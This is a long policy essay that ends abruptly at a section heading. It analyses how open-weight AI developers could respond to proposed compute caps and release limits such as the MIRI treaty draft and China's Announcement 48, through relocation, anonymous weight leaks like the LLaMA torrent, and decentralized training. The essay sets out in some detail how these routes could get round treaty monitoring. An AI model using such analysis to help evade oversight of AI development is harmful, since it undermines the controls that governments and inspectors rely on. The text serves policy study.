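# How open-source AI developers might respond to release limits: relocation, anonymous release and community training

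## What release limits would forbid, and the three responses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish models this way, and programmers elsewhere build on them.

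Some researchers believe that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have drafted international agreements to stop anyone from building it. These drafts include two kinds of rule that would affect open models. A compute cap legally limits the computing a developer may use to train a model. A release limit forbids publishing or transferring a model's weights, or requires a licence to do so. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

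If governments adopted rules of this kind, developers and volunteers who wanted to keep publishing capable models could move to a country outside the agreement, publish anonymously, or pool their own machines over the internet to train a model together. How well these responses would work depends on exactly what the rules forbid.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Most commercial AI companies keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. The company can change the model, refuse a customer or shut down the service. Shivam (2026) explained in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that users of open-weight models run them on their own infrastructure and can fine-tune them for their own purposes. These users do not necessarily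 get the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model.

Publication is practically irreversible because the weights are a file that anyone can copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A publisher can take down its own download page but cannot reach the copies that other people have made. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, adds that even if every copy of a model were gone, one government might be unable to prove this to another. By his figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train but only a single cluster of a few to run. He therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, the worst of his three grades.

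Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing weights does not by itself spread a capability widely, because running a model at scale still requires specialised chips, which mostly sit in large clusters where governments can intervene. The argument holds for mass use but is less reassuring if the concern is a small group that needs only one working copy.

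### Measuring training compute

A treaty needs a quantity that inspectors can check before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They fall back on training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP): single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. For language models the usual approximation is

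C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from counting steps. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

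By this formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or fifty times as much. Under a cap on C, a developer can still trade model size against data. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it could train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion.

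### What the MIRI draft would ban

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body they jointly control does the monitoring. Article IV requires each party to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for post-training, which means further training of an existing model by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, is 10²³ FLOP. The draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a community could not continue training last year's open-weight model under the higher limit.

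Between 10²² FLOP and these ceilings, a developer would need permission. The party concerned must report the run in advance and disclose the training code and data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and on-site US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing before training starts. Below 10²² FLOP there is no oversight. The model in the worked example, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, falls in the monitored band, so training it would be legal only with the inspectors' written approval.

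Developers had already exceeded these ceilings when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the main one threefold, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. They deliberately chose a low figure to leave a margin for improvements in training methods, and they describe the numbers throughout as best guesses.

A second set of rules applies to hardware. Under Article V, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) must be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Parties would list the location, type and quantity of the chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and smaller clusters might have to move into larger monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

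Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the compute limits. They calculate that, on fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At that rate, the 10-billion-parameter model in the example would take about 44 days to train. Someone with 16 H100s could therefore train it alone without owning a cluster that had to be declared, though doing so would break the training rules.

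How the limits affect volunteers depends largely on what counts as a cluster. Chips form one if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". Twenty people who each have one H100 at home do not own a covered cluster while they work separately, but they appear to form one once they train a single model together, however slow their connections. Article II adds a presumption that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so hobbyists who broke the cap could not defend themselves by saying their aims were modest. Article VIII restricts research into distributed or decentralized training methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. If the technical body classed such research as prohibited, parties could not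 fund, host, teach or publish it.

### Publication and non-parties

Scher and colleagues' draft has no article that forbids publishing weights, so a developer who had trained a model lawfully could apparently post it online. Inspectors may demand changes to a training run before they approve it, which might give them some say over release in practice, but the draft doesn't expressly give them that power. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing the use of already published models is not feasible, and aim instead to prevent large modifications to them. The draft is in substance a compute cap, which is meant to deal with dangerous open-weight models by preventing anyone from training them.

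An earlier, much shorter treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author comes closer to a release limit. It has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but above the ceiling parties would prohibit the transfer, possession and use of AI systems as well as their development. Uploading weights presumably counts as transfer and downloading them as possession, so the publisher and every downloader in a party state would break the rule. Miotti and his co-author set no size limit for chip clusters and left the inspection agency to later negotiations. Governments can also limit releases without a treaty. China has proposed restricting exports of weights above certain performance thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

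The two drafts differ most in how they treat states that don't join. Miotti and his co-author urge all states to cooperate but set no specific penalty for refusing. Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to have AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. Article VI of their draft creates a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-party states, and sales of other advanced chips would also need authorisation. Companies in non-party states could still rent computing in party states over the internet, but monitors would watch the chips, and Scher and colleagues mention closing this route too. A state that joined, built up its hardware and then withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. Enforcement would rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action.

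So a developer in a non-party state could be free of the cap, but the parties would try to ensure that it had little to train with.

### Where governments stand

No such treaty is in force, and news up to late November 2026 suggests that this won't change soon. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will did not yet exist. On 19 November, President Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The MIRI draft depends on joint American and Chinese leadership, so US opposition alone is enough to block it for now.

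Washington and Beijing have discussed much narrower measures. Officials talked in September about an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord in that headline concerns the theft and smuggling of AI technology and the security of infrastructure. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is more interest elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. That is still far from a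 treaty text, but they could press for the agency at a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Governments have recently leaned towards encouraging open models. In the Chengdu Statement of 23 July 2026, the digital and AI ministers of APEC (2026), whose 21 member economies include the United States and China, encouraged members to back open-source models and projects whose makers apply "strong security assurance" when building and deploying systems. The commitment is mild, because the ministers only "encourage", acknowledge that members take different approaches to AI policy, and do not define strong security assurance. A rule against publishing models that fail some security test could probably be compatible with the statement, but a blanket ban on open weights would be hard to reconcile with it.

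### What each response would supply

To release a new open-weight model, a developer needs permission to train it, enough computing power, and a way to distribute it. A compute cap takes away the permission, chip controls take away the computing power, and a release limit takes away lawful distribution. Relocation, anonymous release and community training differ in which of these they replace.

| Response | Permission to train | Computing | Distribution |
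|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation to a non-party state | Yes, if the new host allows it | Only what the host has or can obtain | Yes, lawful in the new host country |
| Release without a named publisher | No | No | Yes, whether or not it is lawful |
| Community training over the internet | No | Yes, from many small owners | Partly, since participants may hold copies |

Relocation changes which law applies to a developer, but the developer could have trouble getting hardware, because the MIRI draft's export rules would target the very countries a developer might choose. Anonymous release requires a model that someone has already trained, lawfully or not, so its value depends on which rules governments adopt. Under the Miotti draft, anyone in a party state who wanted to share a model above the ceiling would have a reason to hide their name. The main reason for anonymity under the draft by Scher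 and colleagues would be to conceal that someone had broken the training rules.

Community training is easily confused with the distributed training that large companies already do. Kryś and colleagues distinguish them by how many parties contribute and how many sites house the computing hardware. xAI trained Grok 3 as a single organisation at a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres but coordinated all of them itself, which makes this distributed training. In decentralized training, many independent contributors supply the machines and connect them over the internet, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect organised. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central entity coordinates the work, but they acknowledge that no training protocol had fully achieved this when they wrote, so who owns the machines is the more practical test.

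A government that wants to stop a distributed training run can serve an order on one company. To stop a decentralized run, it may have to deal with dozens or thousands of owners, each holding fewer chips than the registration limit. Splitting the chips among many owners would not make an illegal run legal, because the compute cap applies to the whole run and the definition of a cluster seems to cover their network. But inspectors might struggle to find the chips. By 2025, start-ups had already trained models with around 10 billion parameters across continents, so a run like the worked example above is feasible with decentralized training.

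A developer could also stay and obey the law. Under the MIRI draft, anyone in a party state could fine-tune an existing open-weight model with less than 10²² FLOP and publish the result under their own name, without seeking approval. Each of the three responses is worth the trouble and legal risk only if it produces a noticeably better model than that.

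## Moving to a permissive country

How much freedom a developer gains by relocating depends on which parts of the company it moves, and some are much easier to move than others. Lawyers can re-register a company in weeks and an engineer can carry a model's weights on a portable drive, but moving a large computing cluster is slow and conspicuous. The old government may also claim authority over any of these parts after they have left.

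### What has to move

The company is the easiest part to move. Its founders can set up a holding company in Singapore or Switzerland, transfer the shares to it and sign new contracts from there. This changes which country taxes the company and which regulator supervises its products. It has much less effect on export controls, which depend mainly on the technology and its country of origin. A government can even treat the change of ownership as an export, as China now does.

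Weights are just as easy to move physically, but copying them to a server abroad can legally count as an export, even when the same company owns both machines. American export rules generally don't apply to published technology. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that two Chinese legal scholars argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counts as publishing them under US law. The exemption for published technology doesn't help a developer who wants to leave with an unpublished model.

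Staff can emigrate if they want to and the new country admits them, but some laws still apply to them. Under the American "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The United States can also regulate what its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, and some American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. A country that has agreed to a compute cap could write a similar rule for citizens who train models in countries that have not.

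When a developer moves, its investors and customers mostly stay behind, subject to their own governments' laws. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in Singapore can still count as Chinese if Chinese citizens own at least half of it. If party states banned the use of a relocated developer's models, the developer would lose those markets as well. That would do far more harm to a company with investors to repay than to a university or a volunteer project.

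Getting computing power is the hardest part of relocating. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a purpose-built data centre and roughly 15 megawatts of electricity. The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many countries, and it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A developer can rent computing power in the new country or a third one instead of shipping hardware, but the provider also needs chips and so has reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

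### What China's Announcement 48 proposes

China's latest proposal shows how a government can control these parts separately. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N).

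The entry that matters most to open-weight developers would require a licence for the "core technology" of leading large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), source code, architecture designs and techniques for faster training and inference. A model is covered if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

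Reports differ on whether a model must meet all of these conditions or only one. The announcement doesn't settle this, because the thresholds are in an annex. Three analyses of the annex agree that one is enough. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, joins the conditions with "or", JT&N call them alternative conditions, and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, writes that exceeding any of the three triggers the rule. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, instead described models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

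The Bloomberg version seems to combine two entries. A separate entry covers models that companies train on important data and offer as services, and it has its own exceptions. One applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, and another applies if the data is lawfully public. JT&N warn that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the other controls on core technology. The evidence therefore gives much better support to reading the thresholds as alternatives.

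According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had crossed the compute threshold by 20 October. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the conditions applied jointly, the entry would therefore cover no existing model. As alternatives, they cover at least the four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

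Many large Chinese models need relatively little training compute because they have a mixture-of-experts design, which leaves most parameters idle for any one token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting only the active parameters. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 175 trillion tokens. A Chinese lab short of chips will therefore usually reach the size threshold long before the compute threshold.

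A developer could deliberately stay below 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out, though this would mean giving up plans such as Alibaba's for models with 5 to 10 trillion. The ranking test is harder to plan around because the draft names no official ranking. It refers only to public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency and other qualities, so a modest model that came ninth on one narrow list might need a licence.

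Even so, these thresholds are far looser than a compute cap like the one MIRI proposes. China's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A model like DeepSeek-V3 exceeds that ceiling but would fall below both numerical thresholds in Announcement 48.

### Open release is easier than moving the company

The Chinese draft is less strict about open publication than about private transfer. It exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption cannot by itself cover a first release, when the weights are not yet public. The ministry has promised automatic licensing for first releases. In a question-and-answer statement that the technology news site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that developers could in effect export as soon as they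 had filed.

The practical effect is uncertain. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the process remained unclear. He also thought that new paperwork could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and the global cloud companies that host their models. Akin adds that the easier procedure would apply only to technologies that need a licence, not to those China would prohibit. A lab that trained a model on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and offered the model as a service could not count on automatic approval to release it.

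Still, if the ministry keeps its promise, a Chinese lab may find it easier to release its weights publicly than to sell itself to a foreign buyer. That weakens the case for leaving, because a developer that only wants to publish can do so from within China. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive to release large models before the catalogue becomes final. Once the weights are public, anyone may take them to Singapore, but unpublished checkpoints, training code and efficiency techniques would remain controlled. A team that moved abroad could therefore run its old model freely but would have trouble building the next one.

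For now, Chinese officials encourage developers to use computing abroad as long as they remain Chinese companies. Under the draft, installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, even if the Chinese company owns and fully controls the servers. But in a statement in IT之家, the ministry offers automatic licensing for deployment on a company's own overseas cloud, and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad. Serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website falls outside the controls. The ministry also promises more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries joined as founding members in July, according to Cheung and Wang.

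### The registration rule already in force

One part of Announcement 48 took effect on 16 October and was not delayed for the consultation. Anyone exporting a listed technology must now register with MOFCOM first, even if the export was already under way on that date. This applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of such technology. The ministry can add other situations by notice.

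The provision on ownership and control may apply when a founder moves a Chinese lab under a Singaporean parent company. The listed situations do not include an engineer who resigns and takes a job abroad, although the ministry could add this later or rely on trade secret laws.

The immediate effect of registration is to inform the government. It is not a licence, and JT&N caution against treating it as proof that a technology is already restricted. Companies must name the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value, and must judge for themselves whether the rule applies. ChinaTalk found that the form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its own foreign subsidiaries. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim system like this.

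Early experience suggests that China's registration requirement has not stopped open releases. On 22 October, a social media account of China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is the government's account of two prominent companies in the first week, so it doesn't show how officials would treat a less favoured lab or one that wanted to emigrate.

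The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), which the Korean law firm posted on 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls the changes a proposal. Both firms may have written their notes before the deadline, so the notes are weak evidence of what officials have done since. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, registration remains compulsory and the licensing rules are only a draft.

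The final version could be stricter. At a roundtable that a court body convened in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed allowing the release of basic models after a simple filing, requiring security assessments for frontier models and, in principle, keeping technology that affects national security closed. Cheung and Wang see growing support for such tiers. They also cite a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by early July. If Beijing adopted the closed tier, some developers would have a new reason to leave, but the registration system would already be in place to track departures.

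### The American directive of June 2026

The United States has applied more sweeping export controls to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

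Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, and lawyers have since debated whether access to a model on a company's own servers is an export. China's draft, by contrast, controls the transfer of weights but not access through an API.

The words "any foreign person" matter more for relocation than the shutdown does. A company can escape a rule about territory by moving its servers, but not a rule about nationality, which covers a foreign engineer in San Francisco as much as one in Singapore. An American lab that opened an overseas subsidiary to run a restricted model would presumably need a licence to send the model there, and would then need to check the nationality of the subsidiary's staff.

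Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. They were referring to a January 2025 framework that would have required licences worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Their claim is too strong for closed models, since the June directive shows that the department can act against a single company without a general rule. It is more accurate for weights that are already public. An American developer who wants to publish an open-weight model therefore has little reason to leave at present.

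Chinese developers face more American pressure, and moving abroad would not necessarily relieve it. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of American models without permission. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible. Suppliers need a licence to provide American technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The list can include companies in any country, so the US government could list Moonshot even if it moved to Singapore.

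### What happened to Manus

Manus is the clearest case of Beijing still claiming a say in an AI company's affairs after the company left China. The start-up makes an agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps, such as researching a subject on the web and writing a report. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, taking a few dozen core engineers and cutting most of its remaining Chinese staff. In December 2025 the American company Meta signed a deal to buy it.

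China's commerce ministry opened a review. A security review under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, then led to the reversal of the deal, according to ChinaTalk. The newsletter regards the registration rule on foreign owners and controllers as codifying the same decision. In a future case, Beijing could require a licence on export-control grounds without relying on its powers over investment. China set a precedent in 2020 when it added algorithms to the export-control catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times.

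Manus should have been easy to move. It built its product largely on other companies' models, so it needed engineers and customers more than a large computing cluster. A lab that trains frontier models has more to lose by moving, and more that a government would want to keep in the country.

But the case doesn't show that China can recall every company that leaves. Manus worked from Singapore for months before Beijing acted, prompted by the company's sale to one of the largest American technology companies. If an open-weight developer moved abroad and gave its models away, there would be no acquisition to block. Beijing would have to object to the original transfer of technology, or pressure founders and staff who have family, property or colleagues in China. Founders now know that Beijing may challenge a move long after it seems complete, and investors will probably price that in.

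### Cryptography and RISC-V

Software developers have worked around export controls before. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Programmers in other countries wrote their own. Eric Young and Tim Hudson in Australia created SSLeay, the basis of OpenSSL, which later protected much of the web's traffic. Werner Koch in Germany released the first version of GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program, in 1997. The OpenBSD project, working from Canada, shipped an operating system with strong cryptography.

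By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that the export controls were losing them business to foreign competitors, while campaigners fought in court over whether publishing code is protected speech. In January 2000 the government largely exempted published source code from licensing. Foreign development was one cause, because it had made the controls look increasingly pointless.

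Little of this was strictly relocation. The mathematics was already public, and the foreign programmers wrote new code from it on ordinary computers. Some projects excluded Americans. FreeS/WAN, which encrypted internet connections on Linux, refused code from US citizens and residents so that nobody could call the software an American export.

An AI developer could follow the same plan by founding a new lab abroad instead of moving an old one, with local staff working from published papers and weights. Announcement 48 concerns transfers of technology out of China, so it would apparently not give Beijing control over a model that foreigners trained outside China from public material. The plan works well for avoiding legal claims from the original country, but it doesn't provide chips, which the cryptographers of the 1990s did not need.

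The foundation that maintains RISC-V left the United States because members in other countries feared that American trade restrictions might cut off their access. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic commands that a processor understands, and chip designers anywhere can use it without paying for a licence. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. The foundation announced in 2019 that it would leave and incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020.

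The RISC-V foundation moved its legal seat to Switzerland, but its contributors and manufacturers stayed where they were. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the administration to stop Americans from working with China on RISC-V, and the Commerce Department later replied that it was reviewing the risks. The move makes it harder for the US government to give orders to the foundation, which owns the standard, but American engineers who contribute to it are still subject to American law. An open-model project could protect its name, website and governance in the same way. If it wanted to train models as well, it would also need to find hardware.

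### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

With Bitcoin, the computing itself moved. Miners earn new bitcoins by running specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to find a valid answer. In May and June 2021 Chinese authorities ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses data from mining pools to estimate where miners are, put China's share of the world's mining power at 46 per cent in April 2021, effectively zero in July and about 22 per cent in September.

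Much of the rest went abroad. The American share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, when Kazakhstan had 18 per cent. The network's total power roughly halved by early July and recovered around the end of the year, so the industry took about half a year to replace or relocate the lost capacity.

The Cambridge figures may be unreliable because they depend on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. A fifth of the world's mining power could hardly have disappeared from China and reappeared within two months. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept working in secret, hiding their location at first and growing more confident later. The July figure of zero is therefore probably too low and may overstate how many machines left China.

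In AI too, owners can move valuable computing hardware across borders within months if another country has spare electricity and lets them in, and even a determined ban may leave substantial activity hidden. But a host country may later withdraw access, as Kazakhstan did in January 2022 when it cut off electricity to the cryptocurrency miners whose arrival had strained its power grid.

The differences between cryptocurrency mining and AI training are larger than the similarities. Each mining machine works independently and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can split a mine among ten warehouses with almost no loss of output. Chips that train a large AI model in the usual way constantly exchange results over very fast links, which is why developers put thousands of them in one hall. Training over slower links is possible but less efficient. A single large hall is also much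 easier for inspectors to find than scattered mining sheds.

The miners also had an advantage that AI developers might lack, because no coalition was trying to keep mining machines out of permissive countries. The country that gained most was the United States, which had plenty of land, power and capital. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, the United States would be closed to AI developers as the biggest potential host, and its government would be trying to close the other host countries too.

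### Who could host a frontier developer?

If both the United States and China joined, a host would need AI chips already on its territory, enough electricity, people who can run a large training project, and a government willing to defy both powers. Several countries meet the technical requirements. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly six times the MIRI ceiling. They used Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips.

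A machine of that size could handle much larger training runs than Apertus's. At the optimistic rate that Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, 10,000 of them would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the level of the largest Chinese models, in a little over three weeks, and 10²⁶ in about four months. Real runs may take two or three times as long. Computing power alone also doesn't guarantee quality, and Apertus trailed the best Chinese open models of its time. Even so, a mid-sized country could exceed the proposed cap many times over with hardware it already owns.

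A host country has far less independence when its developers rent their computing. In 2023 a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on machines rented from Amazon, where treaty monitors could have stopped the run.

The chips a host country already has would also age, and replacing them would be its main problem. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands could damage a treaty by staying out and selling freely, but all three rely on the United States for their security and would be among the first it pressed to join.

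China's difficulties suggest how hard it would be to build a separate supply, especially for a smaller state under an export ban, which would start much further behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, according to Cheung and Wang. He had reasons to stress the obstacles to investors, but spending figures also show a large gap. The four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

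The Gulf states have money, energy and large data-centre projects, but those projects depend on American chips and partners. France may be the most plausible European host because it has abundant nuclear power, a tradition of independent foreign policy and an established developer of open-weight models, Mistral. It would still have to choose between one company's freedom to publish and its relations with its closest allies. Switzerland has the machine and a reputation for neutrality, but its economy depends heavily on trade with countries that would be inside the treaty. India has many engineers but much less computing power. Russia might be the most willing to defy Washington, but sanctions already restrict its access to chips, and it might hesitate to offend Beijing. Singapore, where Manus went, depends on good relations with both the United States and China and has little land or spare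 electricity.

Developers who relocate under a joint treaty will therefore most likely train a few models on existing hardware, then fall further behind what they could have built before the treaty. Even that requires a host government to accept sanctions, and perhaps sabotage, for the sake of open publication. If only one of the two powers joined, the decision to relocate would be much easier, because the other could offer developers its own chips, capital and protection.

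## Publishing weights without a named publisher

An anonymous publisher may be breaking the law and relies on the authorities not identifying them, whereas a developer who moves abroad hopes to publish legally. In the best-known leaks so far, someone other than the company that developed the model obtained and published it.

### What anonymity solves

Anonymity mainly protects the publisher from liability. Someone who breaks a release limit could face fines, prosecution or sanctions, and victims of the model's misuse might sue, but all of these require knowing who the publisher is. Even where downloading is also illegal, as under the Miotti draft, prosecutors would struggle to pursue thousands of users.

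Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so investigators would have a short list of suspects even if they couldn't trace the upload. A company that pays for such a training run usually wants to earn money from it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, according to Voice of America's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). An anonymous developer could hardly sign such a contract or use the model's success to attract investors, so anonymity suits leakers and volunteers much better than companies.

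Users also need hardware. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham Webster and Kevin Xu. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 20 of them just to hold the model, more than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities. Twelve H200s, a later chip with 141 gigabytes, would be enough, but they would still cost several hundred thousand dollars. Users can also compress a model, with some loss of quality. An anonymous publisher is also unlikely to answer questions, fix faults or release a better version the following year.

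### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to all of the models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of files with one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

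Meta had trained the largest of the four models, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just over half the MIRI ceiling, and used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about three weeks. Running the models took far less hardware. One user ran the largest on a single A100, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

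Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta responded with a copyright notice dated 20 March, asking GitHub to remove one project (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in that project's network of copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced that the site had received a similar request and invited both sides to discuss it in public.

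These requests removed many of the easy downloads but could not remove the torrents or private copies. They had more effect on people with a reputation to protect. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca but held back its weights while they talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because copyright may not cover weights, which are set by an algorithm rather than a human author. A release limit would give governments a firmer basis for demanding removal. The leak became less important in July 2023, when Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

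### Miqu

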